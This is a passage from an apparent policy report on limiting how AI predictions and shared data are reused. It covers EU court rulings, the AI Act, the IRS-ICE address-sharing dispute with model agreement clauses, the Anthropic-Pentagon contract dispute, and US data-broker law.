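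Further cases may require the court to decide the issue. GFF has filed new complaints against laws passed since the judgment, including one against Bavaria's Palantir-based system, as heise online's *Constitutional complaint against Palantir deployment in Bavaria* reports. Hesse's revised law is also before the court. *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026), which the hackers' association sent to the judges in March, criticises that law for its vague terms and for leaving open which methods may be used.

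### Automated hits on air passengers

The Court of Justice applied similar ideas to flags in 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains*, a Belgian case about passenger name records. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send booking data to a national unit, which compares them with police databases and with criteria for spotting suspicious travellers. The court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. States may use the data only against terrorism and serious crime with an objective link to air travel, and not for other purposes such as general monitoring by intelligence services.

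The units' staff must also review every automated hit individually before passing it to the police, and drop it if they find no reasonable grounds for suspicion. This review is needed because, according to the court's figures, at least five out of six people the systems flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be false alarms. The criteria must be fixed in advance, which rules out self-learning systems that change them without human review. The German judges cited this part of the ruling in 2023.

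This lets the producing institution see the check, unlike in the UK child benefit scheme. But a reviewer who sees only the data that produced the hit may simply agree with it, so a useful review needs another source of information.

### The maker of a decisive score

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless they consent, a contract requires it, or a law with safeguards allows it. Institutions that supply scores used to argue that they made no such decisions. In a case that the Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a bank had refused a woman a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

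The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to their data. If the firm claims trade secrecy, a regulator or judge must weigh that claim against the person's right to an explanation.

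*SCHUFA* gives producing institutions a strong reason to find out what recipients do with their outputs. If the election office removed people almost automatically when the health agency flagged them, the agency could be responsible for an unlawful decision it never meant to make. It could reduce that risk by having staff check each flag, or by refusing to supply offices that do not check flags themselves. The ruling does not help someone whose flag was only one influence among many, and courts have not settled how much influence is enough. The case also concerned a company and a bank, so applying it to two public bodies would extend it, although Article 22 also covers public bodies. In 2025 the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with a looser one that permits most automated decisions if people can contest them and get a human to intervene.

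### The AI Act: systems, not lists

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as products. The rules for a system depend largely on its intended purpose, the use its provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documents. Systems intended for certain uses in fields such as policing, migration, public benefits and credit count as high-risk, and their providers must manage risks, test accuracy and arrange human oversight. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, concludes that police analysis tools will regularly fall into this class. The health agency's model probably does not, since the agency uses it to decide where to post letters, not who qualifies for cover.

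Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk also becomes its provider and takes on all the provider's duties. The original provider must cooperate and hand over information, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. The health agency should therefore state this restriction in its documentation before it lends the model to anyone.

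But Article 25 applies to someone who takes over the system. An immigration agency that received the model and adapted it to find people might become its provider. If it received only the finished list, Article 25 would not apply, because the agency would have changed the purpose of some data, not of an AI system. So the same prediction can reach the same officers with or without a provider's duties, depending on whether the agencies share the model or only its output.

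One provision, Article 5(1)(c), does cover the use of outputs. It bans systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to bad treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. The ban also applies if the treatment is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, it can apply even when one organisation produces the score and another uses it. A single "probably moved" flag is hardly an evaluation of someone's behaviour over time. If the tenant-screening firm combined it with late renewals and missed appointments into a reliability score for landlords, the ban could well apply.

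The ban has been in force since 2 February 2025. Most of the duties for high-risk systems in these fields were due to apply in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, an agency that wants the accuracy tests and documents described in the Act will have to get them from its supplier by contract.

### Binding trained models to a purpose

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to close a gap in purpose limitation that arises when institutions share models. In their example, a university hospital records psychiatric patients, with their consent, and trains a model that predicts depression from a person's voice. An insurer obtains the model and runs it on calls to its hotline. If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not cover the transfer. It does cover the prediction about each caller, but callers will consent because they need insurance. The hospital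 could also give the insurer the anonymised recordings, and the insurer could train its own model. In either case, the purpose limit on the patients' data no longer applies after anonymisation.

Under one proposal, an organisation could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data were collected. Anyone who trains on a dataset would have to trace its original purpose. Before training, developers would assess what else someone could do with the model, including uses they did not intend. If any of these uses were high-risk, the developers would enter the model in a public register. A regulator could forbid open publication and require "hosted access", in which the developer keeps the model and answers queries only from suitable users.

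The argument for regulating models this early is that they can make predictions about people who were never in the training data. The patients may have agreed to the research, but the insurer's callers did not, and a caller cannot trace how the model reached the insurer. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also argue that patients will stop volunteering if research data can end up with insurers, much as enrolees may avoid the health agency.

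The proposal may overstate the gap. The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of EU regulators, concluded in December 2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, so the GDPR will sometimes cover a transfer. But a small model that predicts new addresses from a few columns of data may well contain no personal data, so the gap is real for the health agency.

It is harder to decide what the purpose is. "Medical care", their example of a purpose, might include a hospital's debt collection if lawyers read it broadly. Their formal definition allows only the original purposes, yet elsewhere they allow compatible ones, which would bring back the vague test they criticise. Purpose limitation is hardest to apply to general-purpose models, because developers train them on text that millions of people wrote for many different reasons. A strict rule would prohibit most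 of these models, but a loose one would not restrict them.

Critics of purpose limitation also say that it prevents useful discoveries. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that their rule would encourage research, because hospitals could share models more freely if insurers could not use them. This argument is persuasive for medical research but less so for unforeseen reuses that benefit the public. The rule would need a procedure for approving new purposes, such as a decision by the regulator that keeps the register.

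In the heise online interview *AI models*, Ruschemeier concedes that anonymised datasets are much harder to regulate, since lawmakers must show a harm before restricting people's freedom and cannot presume one from anonymous data. She thinks models are easier to regulate because they need a certain infrastructure and cannot appear everywhere. This is true of the largest models, but a clerk could train an address model on a laptop and email it to another office. For a model that small, the register would depend on the agency's honesty, and hosted access would be the more useful part of the proposal. The health agency can adopt hosted access without waiting for a law by keeping the model on its own computers and refusing to run it for the immigration agency.

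## Writing an agreement whose breach can be recognised

If the health agency shares any of its flags, it will need a written agreement, because American law often stops protecting an output once someone else holds it. Most agencies can write down what the recipient may do, but terms that let someone notice a breach are harder to write.

The agreement that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, signed with ICE in April 2025 is a good test case. The IRS shared address records rather than AI outputs, but software chose which addresses to send and no official reviewed them individually. An agency would probably share a long list of predictions the same way.

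### What section 6103 protects

Section 6103 of the tax code took its present form in 1976, after the Nixon White House had tried to harass people on its "enemies list". It generally makes tax returns and "return information" confidential. In *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent*, a federal court order in a related case, Talwani (2026) explains that the second term is broad and includes data "received by, recorded by, prepared by, furnished to, or collected by" the IRS in connection with a return.

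If the IRS used a model to score taxpayers for likely fraud, the words "prepared by" would make the scores return information even though no taxpayer had supplied them. The duty of confidentiality also binds other federal employees who obtain the information, so it follows the information further than most of the Privacy Act's limits do.

But investigators could get the score more easily than the return. People investigating non-tax crimes generally need a court order to obtain anything a taxpayer filed. They must show reasonable cause to believe that someone has committed a specific crime, and that they cannot reasonably get the information elsewhere. Section 6103(i)(2) requires only a written request for information that the IRS created itself or got from a third party. A court might decide that a score calculated from a return deserves the same protection as the return, but the 1976 distinction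 does not clearly require that.

The written request must come from the head of the agency, its inspector general or one of a few Justice Department officials. It must state:

- the taxpayer's name and address
- the tax years concerned
- the law under which the agency is investigating
- the specific reason why the information is, or may be, relevant

The IRS may then give the information only to employees who are "personally and directly engaged" in that criminal investigation or case, and solely for use in it. The recipient must keep records, restrict access, and return the information or make it undisclosable after using it. Section 6103(i)(2) does not let federal officers share tax information with local police, though some other exceptions do, such as those for emergencies and missing children.

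Taxpayers supply their own names and addresses, but for these requests the law treats both as if they had come from somewhere else. The IRS used to read this as permission only to label other information with the taxpayer's name and address, so it refused requests for addresses alone. It noted in its manual that the requester already had to supply an address to make a request.

### Three failed requests and a fourth

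In February 2025 ICE asked the IRS for the addresses, Social Security numbers, relatives and internet details of about 700,000 people with deportation orders. The IRS refused. On 7 April the two agencies signed their agreement, which repeated the conditions of section 6103(i)(2) almost word for word. It also required ICE to give the date of each deportation order, because ICE planned to investigate people for wilfully staying in the country more than 90 days after a final order. The IRS agreed to review each request for "completeness and validity" and send back any that failed. Ten days later it deleted its manual's rule against address-only requests.

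At first the review worked. In early June ICE asked for addresses for its "full alien population" of 7.6 million people and said its main goal was to "enrich" its data. The IRS rejected the request within two days. ICE then asked for addresses for 7.3 million people. That request lacked a letter from the head of ICE, a specific reason, enough detail about the investigators and a promise about how the data would be used, and the IRS rejected it too.

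On 27 June ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), Treasury officials told the IRS to bypass the official who had been handling legal approval and ask another, who approved the request the same day. The review clause did not specify who had to review requests, so this change did not obviously breach it.

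### How many violations?

ICE's request was a data file with fields for each person's name, taxpayer number and address. The IRS removed people whose deportation orders were too recent and matched the rest against its own records. In most cases the software returned a person's last known address if the name and taxpayer number matched. It checked ICE's address field only for a five- or nine-digit number, to stand in for a postcode, and did not compare the address with the one the IRS held. Law & Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns* quotes the appeals court's finding that "any random five or nine digits" would do.

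On 7 August 2025 the IRS sent ICE 47,289 addresses. It had matched 42,695 of them by taxpayer number and the rest by a second method, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026).

ICE had named one employee, an assistant director, as the person directly engaged in all 1.28 million investigations. Spending one minute on each would have taken that official more than ten years of full-time work. Four other people could retrieve the file, including two systems architects who worked for contractors. ICE later told the Massachusetts court that the data were on the lead architect's work computer and were not yet in any of the databases the agencies had listed for them.

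In February 2026 the IRS admitted that some addresses in ICE's file had been incomplete. Some had no street name, and others just read "Unknown Address". The IRS estimated that this affected less than 5% of the people whose addresses it had sent. But Courthouse News' *DC Circuit signals IRS data deal with ICE likely unlawful* reported that the district judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, had found more than 40,000 violations.

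The numbers differ because the IRS counted bad addresses and the judge counted missing checks. A third count could be based on who received the file.

| What counts as a violation | Number |
|---|---|
| ICE's address was visibly incomplete | Fewer than 2,365 |
| The IRS did not check ICE's address before replying | 42,695 |
| The named official was not personally working on the case | Up to 47,289 |

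The judge's count fits the law better than the IRS estimate does, because the IRS may disclose information only after receiving a request that meets the conditions. Finding six months later that most of the addresses in the file were complete would only show that the IRS had been lucky. The IRS could fairly reply that a name and taxpayer number probably identify someone more reliably than an old address does, so its shortcut may have caused few mix-ups. But Congress also wanted to keep investigators from getting information more easily from the IRS than from the taxpayer, as the IRS's own manual explains.

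An agency that shares predictions should count missing checks too, because it can know the same day whether anyone checked a prediction, often months before it knows whether the prediction was right.

### Why the agreement survived and the procedure did not

The D.C. Circuit ruled separately on the two halves of this arrangement. In February 2026 it let the agreement itself stand against a challenge by immigrant groups. Edwards (2026), writing for the court in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, found that the text of section 6103(i)(2) clearly allows the IRS to disclose addresses, even on their own, in response to a valid request. ICE had to supply an address that it knew to be the taxpayer's, but the address did not have to be current, since an investigator might want to confirm or update an old one.

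The groups also complained that the IRS had changed its interpretation without explaining why. The court held that it could not review the agreement on that ground, because the agreement only restated duties that the law already imposed. The government had assured the judges that the IRS would not answer a request that lacked a name and address, but less than two weeks before the ruling, it told them that the IRS had answered without that information. The judges wrote that they expected the IRS to keep its assurances, and left past disclosures to the other case.

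In September, a different panel of the same court, which included Patricia Millett from the February panel, upheld Kollar-Kotelly's order blocking the matching procedure in that case. The Congressional Research Service explains that the court could review the procedure because it departed from the agreement's requirements. The procedure probably broke the law because it did not require ICE to provide any address for the taxpayer or limit disclosure to people working on the case. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) quotes Judge Cornelia Pillard's objection that the practice "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review".

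The rulings are consistent because the February judges considered whether the IRS could lawfully do what it had agreed to do, while the September judges considered whether its actual conduct was lawful. Both were early rulings on whether the challengers were likely to win. A separate Massachusetts order, which the government has appealed, bars ICE from using the addresses it already has.

The government argued, with some reason, that one person can be directly engaged in thousands of investigations if the investigations begin with a broad look at the data, and that checking for this crime mostly means counting the days since the deportation order. Section 6103 sets no maximum number of cases per investigator, and many investigations begin in a database. But ICE already had the dates and had asked for addresses. The crime also requires that the person stayed wilfully, which a date cannot prove.

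The government also argued that the IRS could rely on ICE's word because the agreement made ICE responsible for naming the right people. Agencies often have to trust each other in this way, and the IRS could not practically have interviewed every ICE officer. But even without interviews, it had reason to doubt that one person was working on 1.28 million cases. Kollar-Kotelly held that the IRS had to administer its own statute and that ICE's promise did not excuse a violation.

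Finally, the government said that the order was hindering criminal investigations. Pillard called this "a gripe with Congress, not the court". Congress could rewrite section 6103 to allow bulk requests, and it would then have to weigh the benefit to investigators against the effect on taxpayers. The Center for Taxpayer Rights, which gives free help to people on low incomes, provided some evidence of that effect when it reported a significant fall in interest in its services. Kollar-Kotelly accepted this as part of the harm that justified her order.

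### Eight clauses for the "probably moved" flag

The IRS agreement was more precise than many. It required ICE to identify its investigators, give reasons and promise to use the addresses only for criminal cases. But it did not specify how anyone would check these requirements, so a single name could satisfy the clause on investigators and five digits could satisfy the one on addresses. The Bloomberg Government commentary *IRS Sharing Taxpayer Info With ICE Is a Data Governance Issue* argues that an agency asking for tax data should have to prove "necessity, precision, security, and auditability" before it gets any records. An agreement can require that proof only if each clause refers to something staff can count or compare.

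Suppose the health agency's offer to post the notices will not work because the election office wants to post its own. Medicaid rules would probably require enrolees' consent, so the health agency shares flags only for those who ticked a consent box on last year's renewal form. The table sets a vague version of each clause beside one that staff could check.

| Clause | Vague version | Checkable version | Sign of a breach |
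|---|---|---|---|
| Named users | Authorised staff may see the flags. | Only the four clerks listed in Schedule A may open a flag, each with a personal login and at most 50 a day. | A login that is not on the list, or a clerk who opens 500 |
| One decision | The Office will use the flags to maintain the voter roll. | The Office will use a flag only to decide whether to post one notice to the predicted address. | A clerk opens a flag and records no decision about a notice |
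| Banned uses | The Office will not misuse the flags. | The Office will not cancel or challenge a registration because of a flag, or change a voter's address without a signed reply. | A flagged voter's record changes and there is no signed reply on file |
| Onward sharing | The Office will share the flags only where appropriate. | The Office will give the flags to nobody else, including contractors. If a law or court requires release, it will tell the Agency ten working days before, or as early as the law allows. | Another body has a flag and the Agency received no warning |
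| Logs | The Office will keep adequate records. | The Office will record who opened each flag, when, and what they decided. It will send the Agency this log every month. | A late log, or more notices than log entries |
| End date | The Office may keep the flags as long as necessary. | This agreement ends on 31 December 2027. The Office may not use a flag more than 60 days after receiving it. | A clerk opens a flag on day 61 |
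| Deletion | The Office will dispose of the flags securely. | The Office will delete each flag and every copy within seven days of its expiry, and a named manager will sign a list of the deleted flags. | The signed list does not match the Agency's list of flags sent |
| Cutting off | The parties will resolve disputes in good faith. | The Agency may stop sending flags at any time without giving a reason. The Office must then stop using those it has. | A clerk opens a flag after the Agency has told the Office to stop |

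The clause on banned uses needs the most care. ICE had promised to use the addresses "solely" for criminal cases, but an ICE official told the Massachusetts court that when officers lack the evidence to prosecute someone, they detain and deport the person under civil law. An address used in a criminal investigation could therefore lead to a deportation, and nobody could easily tell from the outcome whether ICE had kept its promise. The election office's clause avoids this problem by banning results that show up on the voter's record, whatever the clerk intended.

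Advance notice is also worth arguing for. Kollar-Kotelly's order required the IRS to give notice before it made further disclosures to ICE. According to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*, the appeals court approved of this requirement because an unlawful disclosure would probably be "difficult or impossible to remedy".

A prediction needs three more clauses that an address on a tax return does not:

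1. The Office will show the words "predicted address, not confirmed" wherever it displays the address, along with the share of predictions that were right in the Agency's latest test.

2. The Office will tell the Agency how many notices came back undelivered, so that the Agency can measure how well the model works for voters.

3. The Office will get the Agency's written approval before it changes how it checks flags, or uses them to train or run another model.

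HMRC's child benefit scheme went wrong partly because its agreement with the Home Office had no clause like the third.

Even a well-written agreement has limits. It cannot override the election office's duty to open its records to the public, so someone could still ask who received notices. The office could reduce the risk by sending the same notice to people it had identified in other ways, so that being on the list would not reveal who had public health insurance. Enrolees may also have no way to enforce the agreement in court, and it would be slow for the agency to sue another public body. In practice the agency's strongest remedy is to stop sending flags, so it should share them in small batches rather than all at once.

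### When the supplier sets the limits

A government can also face limits on how it uses outputs from its own AI. The company that supplies a model may forbid certain uses in its contract, even though officials generate the outputs and the company never sees them. The best-known dispute over such limits is between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Pentagon.

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person involved. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into the department's AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop either limit. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply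 chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary could exploit.

The Pentagon said it had no plans to do either of the things Anthropic feared, and that the law already restricted them. It objected to a private company deciding how the armed forces could use a tool they had bought. This objection is serious because voters can remove a government but not a supplier, and a commander cannot rely on a product that the company might withdraw halfway through an operation because it disapproves.

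Anthropic replied that the law had not kept up. Officials can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these into a detailed picture of almost anyone. It also argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The first argument is more relevant here, because purpose limitation restricts uses that would otherwise be legal. An agreement that allowed the election office "any lawful use" of the health agency's flags would hardly limit the office.

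But Anthropic's limits would also have been hard to check. "Mass surveillance" does not specify how many people officials may look up, or for what reason, and a company can see little of what happens on a classified network. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed, and after criticism it added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. That ban is also hard to check, because a log can show what officials searched for but not always what they intended. Either company would have done better to limit the number of people per search and require a case number for each search.

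Anthropic sued in March 2026. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, blocked the government's measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend a separate supply chain designation under a different law while it considered the case. That left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies. Neither ruling settled whether a supplier may limit lawful uses. That depends largely on what the two sides agree to.

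Civilian agencies may lose such limits too. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, proposed a contract clause allowing agencies to use AI for any lawful government purpose. The draft would also have stopped AI systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies, and banned suppliers from training their models on government data. It would therefore have strictly limited how suppliers could use the government's data while placing almost no limits on how agencies could use the suppliers' AI. Because the litigation and the draft clause could both change, an agency should check the current terms before it signs.

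The health agency should assume that a supplier's policy will not protect its enrolees. If the immigration agency buys a model under "any lawful use" terms, the supplier will have no contractual reason to object when officers run the "probably moved" list through it. The only limits on the list will be those in the law and in whatever agreement the health agency signed before releasing it.

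## Selling and buying outputs: data brokers

The election office has to follow the health agency's agreement because the office signed it. The tenant-screening firm's customers, and anyone who bought from them, would not have signed any agreement with the agency. The firm is a kind of data broker, a company that collects or infers information about people and sells it to others.

### How brokers make and sell inferences

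A broker usually starts by linking records that seem to concern the same person, such as a loyalty card, an email address and a phone's advertising number. To predict a trait, it trains a model on the records of people known to have it, then scores everyone in its files on how similar their records are. It can sell the result as a list, as a category for advertisers, or as an answer to a query about one person. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, studied nine brokers in 2014 and found that one had 3,000 categories for nearly every American consumer. The Brennan Center's *Joint Comment Regarding the Office of Management and Budget’s Request for Information* (2024), which several civil liberties groups signed, mentions a broker that claims to predict voters' views on political and social issues.

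Buyers often know little about how accurate these predictions are. In 2019 the marketing researchers Nico Neumann, Catherine Tucker and Timothy Whitfield tested audiences that brokers had labelled as male. On average, 42% of the people in them were men, which is worse than picking at random.

After a sale, data can also be used in ways that differ from what the person was told when the data were collected. In 2022 Kenn Dahl, who drove a Chevrolet Bolt, had his car insurance go up by 21%. An insurance agent told him that a report from the broker LexisNexis was one reason. The 258-page report listed 640 trips, with each instance of hard braking and sharp acceleration. General Motors had collected the data through a feature it promoted as a way to become a better driver. LexisNexis had made no promises to Dahl, and his insurer treated the report as a way to assess risk. The FTC later barred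 General Motors from giving drivers' behaviour and location data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

Most chains of brokers are harder to trace. Seven of the nine brokers in the FTC's study supplied data to one another, so a broker might not know what was originally promised about how the data would be used, even if it wanted to honour that promise.

A seller that controls the source of an address can limit what buyers use it for. The US Postal Service lets licensed companies use its change-of-address file to correct mailing lists. Their customers must sign a form accepting that the service is only for preparing mail, and nobody may use it to build lists of recent movers. A customer must also already have a person's old address to get the new one. The health agency could impose the same conditions on a prediction, even though the Postal Service's records were supplied by the people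 themselves. These conditions would not stop brokers from compiling lists of movers from other sources, such as property deeds.

### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

Dahl could get his file because the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers reports that brokers sell to insurers. The Act predates the 1973 committee's principles and was the first federal law to tie a score to a list of permitted uses. It applies to "consumer reports". These include any information that a consumer reporting agency communicates about someone's credit, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of living, if the information is used, expected to be used or collected to help decide whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or certain other things. A score or flag can therefore be a consumer report, just as a record can.

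The Act controls the sale in four ways.

1. The agency may supply a report only for a permissible purpose. These include lending, hiring, insurance and transactions that the person started, such as applying to rent a flat. A court order or the person's written instructions will also do.

2. The buyer must identify itself, certify the purpose and promise not to use the report for any other.

3. The agency must make a reasonable effort to verify a new buyer's identity and stated uses. It may not supply a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the buyer will misuse it.

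4. A buyer who refuses someone, or offers worse terms, because of a report must tell the person which agency supplied it. The person can then get a free copy and dispute any errors, which the agency normally has 30 days to investigate.

The third duty has mattered most in practice, because dishonest buyers will certify falsely. In 2005 the broker ChoicePoint admitted that it had sold personal details to identity thieves posing as small businesses. The FTC said that more than 163,000 people were affected and that ChoicePoint had missed obvious warnings, such as applicants who gave a commercial mail drop as their business address. ChoicePoint paid a $10 million penalty and $5 million to compensate victims.

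Phone companies made a similar mistake outside the Act. AT&T and Verizon sold access to customers' locations through intermediaries and relied on contracts that required firms further down the chain to get consent. One of those firms, Securus, let police locate a phone if they uploaded a legal document. A Missouri sheriff uploaded pages from training manuals and his insurance policies, and got the locations. The communications regulator fined the phone companies, and Techdirt's *location data* reports that the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in the regulator's favour in June 2026.

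Courts have also applied the Act to an output. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report flagged him as a match for a name on a Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such flags, but in 2021 the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a business could claim damages for the false flag. The same law would cover such a flag if a learned model produced it. The ruling may make it hard to sue over a wrong prediction before a broker has sold it.

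### Identity and address products

Whether the Act applies depends largely on what the information is for. Brokers can sell similar facts in two products, one for deciding who gets a loan and one for finding or identifying people, and argue that the Act covers only the first. According to American Banker's *CFPB kills proposal to rein in data brokers*, many companies verify identities with "credit header" data, which includes the name, address, Social Security number and other details at the top of a credit report. A federal district court accepted in 2001 that such details were not a consumer report. A separate financial privacy law restricts their resale but allows uses such as preventing fraud. Thomson Reuters says that CLEAR, probably one of the address sources for ICE's ELITE tool, does not supply consumer reports.

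A disclaimer alone does not keep a data broker from being treated as a consumer reporting agency. Spokeo, a people-search site, told users it was not one, but it had marketed its profiles to recruiters. It paid $800,000 to settle with the FTC in 2012.

In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed a rule to extend the Act's coverage. It would have treated many credit header details as consumer reports, and covered brokers that sold facts such as income or credit scores, regardless of the buyer's purpose. It would also have required consent on a separate form, not in a clause buried in other terms. According to Orrick's *CFPB withdraws its proposed rule on data brokers* (2025), the proposal would have limited sales for purposes outside the Act, such as marketing.

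The CFPB (2025) withdrew the proposal in May 2025, under new leadership. It said much of the rule was "not aligned with the Bureau's current interpretation" of the Act (MLex, *US CFPB drops data broker rulemaking*, 2025). CDIA (2025), the credit reporting industry's trade association, had argued that the rule contradicted the Act's plain text and exceeded the bureau's powers.

The industry had a reasonable legal argument, since the Act's definition depends on eligibility and the 2001 ruling supported it. Its practical argument about fraud is weaker, because a bank checking a new borrower's identity already has a permissible purpose. The rule would have most affected buyers without one. It would still have left one gap, because the Act lets a consumer reporting agency give any government agency a person's name, current and former addresses, and employers, even if the government agency has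 no permissible purpose.

### FTC orders against location data sellers

The FTC can act against brokers outside the Act if their practices are unfair or deceptive. In December 2024 it accused Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel of selling location data without checking that people had consented. Gravy had also drawn virtual boundaries around places and sold lists of people who had attended events related to medical conditions or religion. The FTC brought a separate case against Mobilewalla, whose data had helped clients identify protesters. The companies settled, and orders that became final in January 2025 ban them from selling data that reveal visits to sensitive places such as clinics, places of worship and military sites. Gravy and Venntel also had to delete past location data and products made from them, unless they obtained consent or made the data harmless.

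The order against Gravy and Venntel does not apply to national security work by federal agencies, or to federal officers responding to an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An earlier order against X-Mode exempts location data collected abroad for security purposes. The emergency exception is narrow, but the national security exception could cover a lot of Venntel's business, since the company specialised in selling to the government. Both orders bind only the companies they name.

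The commissioners disagreed about whether selling sensitive inferences was unlawful. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman the next month, supported the charges about selling location data without proper consent but opposed the charge about selling sensitive inferences. He thought the companies had broken the law in how they obtained the data, and that drawing conclusions about people was not unlawful in itself. If his view prevails, a broker that obtained its data properly could sell predictions of illness or religion without breaking the FTC's general rules, and purpose limitation would apply to the original data but not to outputs inferred from it.

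### Government purchases

The exceptions matter because agencies can buy data that they would need a warrant to demand. In *Carpenter* (2018) the U.S. Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of location records. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended the protection to short periods. Police looking for a robber had obtained Google's location data for phones within 150 metres of a credit union, and the court held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment. The vote was six to three, according to *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail* (Macdonald, 2026).

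Agencies maintain that these rulings apply when the government compels a company to disclose data, not when the company sells it. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) recounts a 2020 report that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. The FBI told the Senate in March 2026 that it was buying location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026).

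The agencies argue that the purchases are lawful and useful, and that anyone else can make them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2024), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, says that commercial data often provide "critical intelligence value" but acknowledges that they can reveal intimate details. The U.S. Space Force (2026) calls them a "fundamentally essential" source. Foreign governments buy them too. *Closing the Front Door* (Licata, 2026) describes adversaries buying the locations of US troops. EPIC's *Lawfare* (2026) notes that 33 brokers reported to California that in 2025 they had sold data to, or shared it with, buyers tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

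It would be odd if Iran could buy a list that the Pentagon could not, but that is a better argument for restricting sales than for letting American agencies buy too, since Iran cannot arrest or deport people in the United States. The Justice Department's 2025 rules ban many bulk sales to countries such as Iran and require US brokers to have other foreign buyers promise by contract not to resell the data to those countries.

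Critics say purchases let agencies overrule decisions that courts and Congress have already made. The Brennan Center cites a 1986 law that stops phone and internet companies from giving the government certain customer records without legal process, but does not stop them from selling the records to a broker, who can sell them to the government. The critics also point to poor controls. The DHS inspector general found that three of the department's agencies had bought phone location data before completing the required privacy assessments, and that one employee had used such data to track coworkers. Critics on the left are joined by the libertarian Cato Institute, which also wants the loophole closed.

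The agencies' consent argument looks weaker since *Chatrie*. The Secret Service had argued that people agreed to tracking when they accepted an app's terms. In *Chatrie*, the government similarly argued that users chose to turn on Google's location history. The court rejected this, partly because Google kept prompting users to turn it on and warned that their devices might not work correctly otherwise. But the police in that case demanded the data rather than buying it, so the court has not decided whether buying data is a search.

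AI makes purchased data more revealing. Just Security cites studies in which language models matched anonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and inferred people's politics from text that did not mention politics. An analyst could ask a model to list everyone in a dataset who is likely to join a protest. Some of the answers would be wrong, and one study found that five models overestimated their chance of being right by 20% to 60%. Agencies can also buy inferences that a company has already made. A planned portal for intelligence purchases would cover products such as sentiment analysis and video analytics, according to The Intercept (2025). In *Carpenter* the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the government can avoid a search by inferring a location from less precise data, but it has not considered a case in which a company made the inference first.

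### The intelligence agencies' own rules

ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) asks agencies to give extra protection to "sensitive" commercial data. A dataset is sensitive if the agency judges that it contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information, or more than a trivial volume of activity that shows a pattern of life. The agency also chooses among safeguards such as restricted access and written approval. Just Security's *Assessing the Intelligence Community’s Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* welcomes the consistency the framework might bring but objects to the wide discretion it gives agencies, and notes that they may still buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

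A test based on volume also works poorly for outputs. A thousand location points might count as a pattern of life, but a single line reading "probably attends this mosque" reveals as much. A file of such lines about a million people would probably qualify as sensitive, but an agency that bought answers one person at a time might conclude that it had little to protect.

ODNI published its first public report on data purchases in September 2026. Sherman's *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* (2026) argues that police agencies should have to disclose theirs as well. Rules on AI have become vaguer. In June 2026, President Trump replaced the Biden administration's framework for national security AI with a memorandum that requires respect for civil liberties but, according to Just Security, gives no details. The ban on domestic surveillance in OpenAI's Pentagon contract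 covers bought data, but Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal with the Department of Defense* warns that the word "deliberate" in the ban could exempt monitoring that officials describe as incidental.

### Where Congress stands

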